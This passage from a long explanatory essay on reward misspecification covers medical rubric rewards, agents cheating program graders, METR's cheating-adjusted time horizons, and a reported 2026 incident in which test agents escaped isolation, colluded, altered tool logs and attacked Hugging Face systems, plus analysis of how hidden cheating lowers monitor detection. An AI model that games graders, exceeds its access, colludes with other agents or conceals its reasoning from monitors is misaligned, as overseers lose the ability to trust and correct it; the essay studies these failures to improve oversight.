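The model that learned self-praise ended up scoring below the untrained model's 42.8. Self-praise also took the longest to spread. The researchers suggest that a feature spreads early if it often appears in good answers, because training then reinforces the feature along with the answers' quality. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones. These results show what a known bias can do, but not how often ordinary judges have one. The same model also produced both the reward and the score without the bonus, so that score can't be used to detect the model's own biases.

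### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better judge did not solve the problem. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

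On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their average length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, because they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

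The instructions for the judges without rubrics may also have affected the result. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate answer. Patients might well agree with this ranking, but judges with other instructions might have preferred the trained model more often.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar split using physicians' criteria. HealthBench has detailed criteria for each conversation and a smaller set of 34 consensus criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. The researchers call the score on the detailed criteria *coverage* and the score on the consensus criteria *appropriateness*. In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria that applied, one of which requires a clear emergency referral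 that the surrounding text doesn't obscure.

The size of the drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, but only 8.2 when Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, graded the same answers. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of consensus criteria before training and about 45% after it. Some of the gap between reward and quality may therefore come from a lenient judge as well as from the rubric.

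### Criteria that must hold together

The long answer in the example wins because its other points make up for the missing warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries to prevent this by sorting criteria into groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

R = Σ Wₖ × (q₁ × q₂ × …) / Σ Wₖ

Here, Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and each q is 1 if the answer satisfies that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the designers put the criteria for warning signs and avoiding a certain diagnosis in one group, and those for the accident and whiplash in another. The short answer earns the first group's 19 points and the long answer earns the second group's 15. The short answer now gets the higher reward, 0.56 compared with 0.44.

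The paper's full method, called ProRubric, has a language model write groups that follow the steps of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and planning tests. Each group also has a *failure clause* describing a mistake that cancels all its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers compared several versions using the same training questions:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
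|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric plus a criterion for staying on the question | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Giving each answer a single overall mark worked as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the main benefit comes from not adding up separate marks for each criterion.

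All of these models still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so an answer to the car-accident question can fail the emergency group, which has 59 of the rubric's 233 points, and still score 0.75. When judges compared answers from the ProRubric-trained model and the untrained model without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the ProRubric answers, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

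Imitation did better than any of these rewards on appropriateness. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate answers that had each received the highest rubric score out of six. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. Using a rubric to choose examples may therefore be safer than using it as a reward, which a model can keep learning to exploit. But the imitating model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ProRubric.

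### Which remedies address which fault

A stronger judge reduces false credit, but it can't penalise a mistake that the rubric ignores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the strong judge cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the 7-point scale.

Several judges could reduce false credit further if the reward required them all to agree. The experiments used panels only to measure quality, so they don't show how well a panel would work as a reward. A panel would help less if its members made the same mistakes, and the weak and strong judges made a similar mix of errors, which suggests they might. Like a single strong judge, a panel would not add criteria missing from the rubric.

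For each criterion, MetaRubric has the judge score whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion receives the lowest of these three scores. If a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives and the model never asks, the score for required content should be zero, and so should the criterion's score, however well the rest of the answer reads.

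MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional guidelines no longer earns credit. The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on other answers and preserves the original requirement. These revisions make criteria clearer but can't add a requirement that the rubric's writers forgot. GPT-5.4-mini supplied both the reward and the reference judgments, so the two could share errors.

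The method also gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often fails, but each weight can change by a factor of at most 1.2. In the example, this could raise the weight of the warning signs from 10 to 12 and cut the combined weight of the accident and whiplash criteria from 15 to 12.5, which would still leave the long answer half a point ahead.

On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score from 8.8 to 13.0. Ordinary GRPO reached 10.6, but a variant called Dr. GRPO reached 13.3 without revising the rubric. Removing MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered its score by 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

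Grouped criteria and failure clauses address the second fault, as does a general criterion for answering the question, staying within its scope and suiting the user. Adding this general criterion to the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. However, the criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so part of the gain may come from training on something close to the test.

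Designers can also use other methods to detect when training has gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how probable those answers were for the same model with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. With the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Designers could stop training at that point without paying for a panel. But the method uses answers written to the rubric as the standard, so it is poorly suited to finding omissions in the rubric.

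Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. In the three HealthBench runs where the model exploited a planted bias, the agent estimated when this began to within seven steps of the reference. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed all three. The agent doesn't correct the reward, and the researchers tested it only on runs with a single planted bias.

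### What a HealthBench score says about patients

A HealthBench score is a judge model's estimate of how well a written answer meets physicians' criteria. The score can support a claim that a model mentions more of the relevant facts or gives clearer referrals, but it doesn't show that patients understood the advice, followed it or got better.

The score also depends on which model judges the answers. On the consensus criteria, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 78.0 with Doubao-lite as the judge, 54.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.7 with GPT-5.6-luna. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, and scores from different judges aren't comparable.

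Agreement with physicians is a useful check on the judge, although even perfect agreement would show only that the judge marks answers as physicians do. Balanced F1, which accounts for both kinds of marking error, was 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about how complex an answer should be, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. The judge's lower score on these criteria is a serious weakness for experiments in which training makes answers much longer.

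HealthBench can detect some reward hacking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. But HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76%) on criteria that reward answers for what they contain.

With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 over training. But when the panel rated overall quality on HealthBench conversations without the rubric, its average rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7. A model can therefore improve on the benchmark while its answers get slightly worse by another reasonable standard.

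Using HealthBench as a reward makes it a weaker test. Fan and Yoon trained on other HealthBench conversations and kept the Hard set for testing, so the model could not learn the test questions. But the training and test rubrics share a style and may have the same gaps. Physician criteria of a different kind, like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, are a better check.

The same paper tested single replies, although doctors often ask questions before giving advice. To support a claim about effects on patients, researchers would need to give real users different versions of a chatbot and record what those users did next, such as whether people with an emergency sought care in time.

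### Rubrics in deployed systems

The four experiments trained small research models, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns against using its models for medical advice. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the problem did not shrink as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but those results can't show what happens in much larger commercial systems with other training data and safeguards.

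The evidence on deployed systems is more about how they are tested than how they are trained. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites OpenAI's 2025 safety report on GPT-5 as an example of a company using rubrics to evaluate a leading model. It also cites the 2026 report on GPT-5.5 as evidence that such evaluations now penalise longer answers on HealthBench. This penalty would discourage some of the padding seen in the experiments, although halving the length limit did little to improve appropriateness.

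Testing a model with rubrics doesn't show that its developer trained it on them. If a developer did both, the release tests could miss the same problems as the reward, much as OpenAI's A/B test measured the same user approval that its new reward encouraged. To check for this, an outside researcher would need to know the training criteria, how the points were combined and which judge awarded them.

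## Tool-using agents and the programs that score them

Language models can now write and run code, operate a browser and change files. A model that works this way is an *agent*, and for many of its tasks a program can do the grading instead of a judge model like those that mark medical answers. When the agent finishes, the program inspects the result, for example by running tests on the agent's code. In the simplest version,

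R = 1 if the end state s_T passes every check, and 0 otherwise

The program always gives the same end state the same score, and confident writing doesn't change it. But the reward depends only on the parts of the end state that the program checks. An agent that repairs a website and deletes a colleague's files earns the same 1 point as an agent that only repairs the website. The driving rewards had missing attributes too, but a tool-using agent can affect anything its computer can reach, so its designers can miss far more of them.

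### Tests that pass when the software is wrong

Suppose an agent must write a function that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a century year must divide by 400. The test program tries 2000, 2023 and 2024. Three different functions pass:

| Function | Answer for 1900 | Answer for 2028 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Right | Right | 1 |
| "Yes" for every fourth year | Wrong | Right | 1 |
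| "Yes" for 2000 and 2024 only | Right | Wrong | 1 |

Adding 1900 to the tests for a leap-year function would catch a version that accepts every fourth year, because 1900 was not a leap year. Adding 2028 would catch a version that only lists the tested answers, unless the agent could read the tests and add 2028 to its list. Designers therefore hide the tests, but an agent's tools may let it find them.

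In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a weakness in the setup, gained access to the original and copied it. The copy passed, so the agent earned a reward, and training reinforced the copying.

Another task required a social-media post to show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time. OpenAI reports that such cases also earned a reward. It tries to repair faulty tasks, but its training runs are so large that it struggles to ensure every task has an intended solution.

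Impossible tasks distort training even when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent attempts such a task eight times. In seven attempts it reports the problem and earns 0, and in one it cheats and earns 1. The average reward is 0.125, so a method such as GRPO, which reinforces above-average attempts, reinforces only the cheating.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes test results hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected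 cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. The last column of the table shows how the same choice would affect an invented set of ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Success rate in the example |
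|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2/10 = 20% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2/5 = 40% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | 7/10 = 70% |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a way to cheat. It can also overstate that ability, because cheating that METR fails to detect still counts as success.

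Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated is sound only if the remaining attempts are typical, and they aren't if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheats as successes measures how well the model can pass the check by any means. The result is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

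METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different figures. The ranking of models also depends on the scoring rule. METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is above the 11.3-hour figure but far below the 270-hour one.

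METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models in software and research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

If a developer trains a model on whether its work passes a program's check, any cheat that passes earns the same full reward as a real success, and the model becomes more likely to repeat the cheat.

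### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

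The ExploitGym test gives an agent a known weakness in a piece of software, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string, called a *flag*, as proof of success. The instructions allowed only that weakness and warned that other methods would fail. But OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains.

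Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If that higher rate holds for the same 898 tasks, models must have obtained correct flags for some impossible ones by other means, and the program counted those as solved.

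About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a model would read their transcripts to see whether they had used the required weakness. OpenAI had not included such a check. METR concludes that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to deceive the check they expected, and that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

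### What the records show about motive

Both reports infer the agents' motives from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Some findings need little interpretation. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried to.

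METR's conclusion about the main motive involves more inference. Its investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could give each agent several labels, and it labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one primary motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records.

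The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. The two motives also overlap, because an agent might want another agent's records for the answer or for clues about the scorer. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The labels are good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread, but weaker evidence that it was the main motive.

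The agents were also not simply trying to raise their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. For example, one experiment required an agent to disable the software it had to exploit, with no way to restore it. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them.

### Whether training rewards caused it

The incident happened during tests rather than training, so rewards could have influenced it only through the models' earlier training. METR did not investigate this possibility because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. OpenAI investigated it by searching the written reasoning from past training runs.

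It found that cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In a run that helped produce the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for it. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began with training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool.

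This is evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour before July and that the behaviour then increased. It does not establish how much the rewards contributed to the attack. OpenAI also blames the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods, and the messages from other agents. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without rewarding the cheating and give it the same tests, but it reports no such experiment.

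According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR's August report covers neither question.

### Penalties for exceeding the task's scope

OpenAI plans to more widely use reward models that check for unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training and discourage it. A program that checks only the end state gives full marks to an agent that reaches it by exceeding its authority, and a penalty from such a reward model could offset those marks. OpenAI also plans to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures, to correct weaknesses in its graders, and to set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears in a training run.

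OpenAI reports no tests of these changes. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result is encouraging, but it comes from changing the agents' instructions and software, not their reward.

A penalty works only if the grader detects enough of the misbehaviour. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0, and a grader detects a share d of cheats and subtracts c points for each. The average reward for a successful cheat is

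1 − d × c

With a detection rate of d = 0.5 and a penalty of c = 3, cheating averages −0.5 points, so honesty scores higher. But if the agent learns to hide its cheating and d falls to 0.2, the average rises to +0.4, and concealed cheating scores higher than honesty. A larger penalty would help, but it would also make the grader's mistakes more harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of honest successes, a penalty of 3 already lowers their average score by 0.15 points. OpenAI notes that such mistakes are hard to avoid because users sometimes want the agent to find a shortcut.

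Giving partial credit for an honest report of failure would also make cheating less attractive. But if the report earned 0.2 points, an agent would score higher on average by giving up on any task where its chance of an honest success was below 20%. Designers could restrict the credit to tasks they know to be impossible, but they would have to identify those tasks first.

A grader that examines the agent's actions also needs records that the agent can't change. METR found altered tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive.

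OpenAI is also tightening the limits on what agents can access. This removes actions instead of penalizing them, as a constraint on drug doses does.

### Hiding the written reasoning from graders

The agents' written reasoning was the main evidence in both investigations. A grader could also use it to penalize any agent that writes about cheating, but OpenAI tries not to do this. Its reason, given in March 2025 and quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, is that training directly on the reasoning may improve results in the short run but does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can teach a model to hide its intent. In the example above, an agent that stopped writing about its cheating would lower d without cheating any less.

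OpenAI therefore separates monitoring from grading. Monitors read the reasoning and alert staff, while the graders that set the reward should not see it. OpenAI is extending this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after studying the incident closely.

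The incident offers some support for keeping agents' reasoning away from graders. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but METR saw no sign that they cared about disguising their reasoning, which often described the deception openly. METR suggests that OpenAI's policy may explain this, but also that the agents may have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of scorers. Comparing a model trained with graders that saw its reasoning to one trained with graders that didn't would provide stronger evidence.

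Developers have sometimes accidentally broken the rule against showing graders a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which this happened at OpenAI. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

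In June, METR described GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose monitors catch 40 cheats in 1,000 attempts before a change to the reward and 10 in 1,000 afterwards. If they catch 80% of cheats both times, cheating has fallen from 50 cases to 12 or 13. If their detection rate has dropped from 80% to 20%, there are still 50 cases.

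## How the reward errors compare across the cases

The table compares the seven cases. The phone-message case is the toothbrushing app Oralytics, and the approval case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

| Case | True objective | Reward or target | Delay before the reward | What the score missed | Who found the fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Arrive safely | Points for progress and driving style, minus collisions | Seconds to the length of a trip | Comfort and other effects | Knox and colleagues, 2021 | Published rewards, simulation |
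| Sepsis | Survival, with a life the patient wants | +100 or −100 for survival at 90 days | Up to 90 days | Some illnesses, patients' wishes | Other researchers, 2019–2020; some of the designers, 2022 | Hospital records |
| Phone messages | Healthy teeth | Brushing quality minus a cost for frequent messages | Hours for brushing, weeks for fatigue | How tired users are of messages | The designers, before the trial, 2022 | Simulation, then a trial |
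| Care management | Extra care for those who need it most | Next year's medical costs | One year | Illness that led to little spending | Outside researchers, 2019 | Records from a deployed system |
| Approval | Advice that helps | Thumbs ratings, among other signals | Seconds or minutes | Whether the advice was right | OpenAI, within days | Deployment |
| Medical rubrics | Accurate, suitable answers | A judge model's marks on a checklist | Almost none | Mistakes that no criterion covers | Four research teams, 2026 | Training experiments |
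| Tool-using agents | Finish the task by permitted means | 1 point if the end state passes a program's checks | The length of the task | How the agent reached the end state | METR and OpenAI, 2026 | Tests, training logs, a real break-in |

In most cases, people found the fault using information that the reward left out. Knox and colleagues compared driving rewards with human crash rates. Researchers read the medical notes of sepsis patients and the laboratory results of patients with care-management scores. The usual measures of success could not have exposed these faults, because they left out the same information. For example, the care-management score predicted cost accurately, and OpenAI's A/B test measured approval. Oralytics is the exception, because its designers expected the fault and tried to correct it before the trial.

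Rewards with longer delays were not always worse. Survival at 90 days makes it hard to tell which decisions helped, but it is much closer to what people want than an immediate thumbs-up.

Some faults were also easier to notice than others. Users saw flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A doctor looking at one patient's care-management score could not have seen that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of records.

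### Wrong weights, wrong measures and narrow scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort reward errors into three types. Their examples concern a city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions:

- *Wrong weights*: The reward counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, it penalizes acceleration, which burns fuel, too little.
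- *Wrong measure*: The reward uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Narrow scope*: The reward covers only some of the places or times that matter. If the city measures speed only on highways, congestion can move to local streets.

The researchers built nine faulty rewards for four simulations to learn when such errors do harm. Depending on the simulation, an agent controls a few cars in traffic, sets social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each faulty reward, varying the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, and scored them on the true reward.

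| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | – |
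| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Measure | Yes | No |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | – |

One of the four weighting errors did harm, compared with three of the four wrong measures. Four cases of each are too few to conclude that weighting errors are usually mild, and the driving rewards show how bad such errors can be when a penalty is thousands of times too small.

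The abrupt failures are the most worrying result. In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy reward is average speed. Agents with small networks merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, the agents stop their cars on the ramp instead. If 18 cars on the highway and 2 from the ramp all travel at 20 metres per second after merging, the average speed is 20. If the 2 stay on the ramp and the other 18 travel at 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the passengers on the ramp never reach their destinations.

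Testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Agents that could control a car's acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In *Riverraid*, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the researchers list this proxy as harmless in their summary.

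People with different objectives may also disagree about whether a policy has failed. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of illness, but a health ministry might prefer the policy.

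These are small simulations with faults the researchers built in, so they don't show how often more capable systems will do worse. Mahmoud and colleagues did not find that larger models did worse in their medical-rubric experiments, but their largest model was less than five times the size of their smallest. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

### Where the seven cases fit

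| Case | Closest type | Reason | What the type leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Wrong weights | Penalties for crashes are far too small | Some terms reward a way of driving instead of a result |
| Sepsis | None | Survival is close to the objective | Rare doses have too few records |
| Phone messages | Narrow scope | The next brushing session does not reflect later fatigue | The right correction depends on the learning algorithm |
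| Care management | Wrong measure | Cost stands in for need | The system predicts and does not act |
| Approval | Wrong measure | Liking an answer stands in for being helped | The chatbot can change what the user believes |
| Medical rubrics | Wrong weights and narrow scope | Minor points outweigh a missing warning, and few criteria penalize mistakes | The judge credits content that isn't there |
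| Tool-using agents | Narrow scope | The program checks only part of the end state | Some tasks have no honest solution |

The scheme is most useful when the type of error suggests a repair. Driving rewards need a larger collision penalty, and the care-management score needed a new target. A better reward would not solve the problem in the sepsis case, where six patients' records provide too little information.

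Pan and colleagues could calculate each proxy exactly from what happened in the simulation. Thumbs ratings and rubric marks also depend on the rater, so a rubric with the right criteria and weights can still produce the wrong reward if the rater marks a response incorrectly. The fix in that case is to use a better-informed or more careful rater.

The Oralytics reward also cannot be judged under the scheme without considering the algorithm that uses it, because the cost term that suits a bandit would be a mistake for an algorithm that plans ahead.

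Some errors fit more than one type. Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost as a wrong measure, but it could equally be treated as a weight of zero. The approval reward also has a narrow scope in time, because users rate an answer before they know its consequences.

### Why a good proxy fails under optimization

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. Among the four environments, they found a negative correlation only when average speed replaced commuting time at the merge. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

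Suppose a system must repeatedly choose one of three options:

| Option | How often present practice picks it | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1% | −10 | 2 |

Under present practice, the average true value is 0.489 and the average proxy value is 0.501. The two values have a covariance of 0.234 and standard deviations of 0.600 and 0.502, so their correlation is

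0.234 / (0.600 × 0.502) ≈ 0.78

A system that maximises the proxy picks C every time, and the average true value falls from 0.489 to −10.

The correlation is high because present practice almost never picks C. If it picked C 1% of the time and B 49%, the correlation would fall to 0.15 and the designers would probably notice the problem. With C at 0.1%, a record of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of not including C, in which case the correlation would be 1. The marketing messages that their proxy ranked backwards posed a similar problem.

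The rubric experiments show the same change during training. In the science run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the stronger panel on 75.8% of criteria before training. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected 75% of the judge's new credits, weighted by importance. The first figure covers all criteria and the second only new credits, but they show why a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers training produces.

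### A definition based on present practice

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a *base policy*, such as what doctors or drivers do now. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, so not every disappointing result qualifies.

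In the example, always picking C is reward hacking because −10 is less than 0.489. A policy that raised the average to 0.6 would not be reward hacking, even though always picking B would give 1. The definition also excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If designers accidentally rewarded crashes, the result would be terrible, but it would not count as reward hacking because the reward was never a proxy for safe driving.

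The definition fits the rubric experiments well, because the untrained model is a natural base policy and some of the trained models gave less appropriate answers than it did. Nobody knows the true return of the sepsis system's new policy, so whether it meets the definition is unknown.

Knox and colleagues object to the term itself, because it seems to blame the agent for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

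### Staying close to present practice

In the example, the correlation broke down on an option that present practice rarely picks. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far a new policy can depart from the base policy. They prove that

(gain in true return) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here, both gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing each choice's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, averaging these ratios over the new policy's choices, and subtracting 1. A policy that always picks C makes that choice 1,000 times as often as present practice does, so its χ² is 999. For a policy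 that always picks B, χ² is about 1.

For B, the proxy gain is 0.499, or 0.994 standard deviations. The square root is about 0.631, so the gain in true reward is at least (0.994 − 0.631)/0.777 = 0.468 standard deviations, or 0.28 points.

| Policy | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1 | +0.50 | At least +0.28 | +0.51 |
| Always C | 999 | +1.50 | No worse than −13.1 | −10.5 |

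To use the bound in training, designers subtract a penalty from the proxy return:

(proxy return) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²)

The policy that maximises this quantity picks B about 99.5% of the time and C about 0.5%. Its average true value is about 0.94, nearly double that of present practice, but it picks the harmful option five times as often.

The proof requires the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does. Designers also need to know r, which they can't calculate without some measure of the true reward. If the right side is above zero, the true return has risen, but the result does not ensure that a better policy exists.

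### Penalties on actions and on situations

Chatbot developers already penalize departures from an earlier model, usually with another measure called the *KL divergence*, which increases much more slowly than χ² as choices become rarer. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.7 for always picking B and 6.9 for always picking C, a tenfold difference, while χ² differs by a factor of about 1,000.

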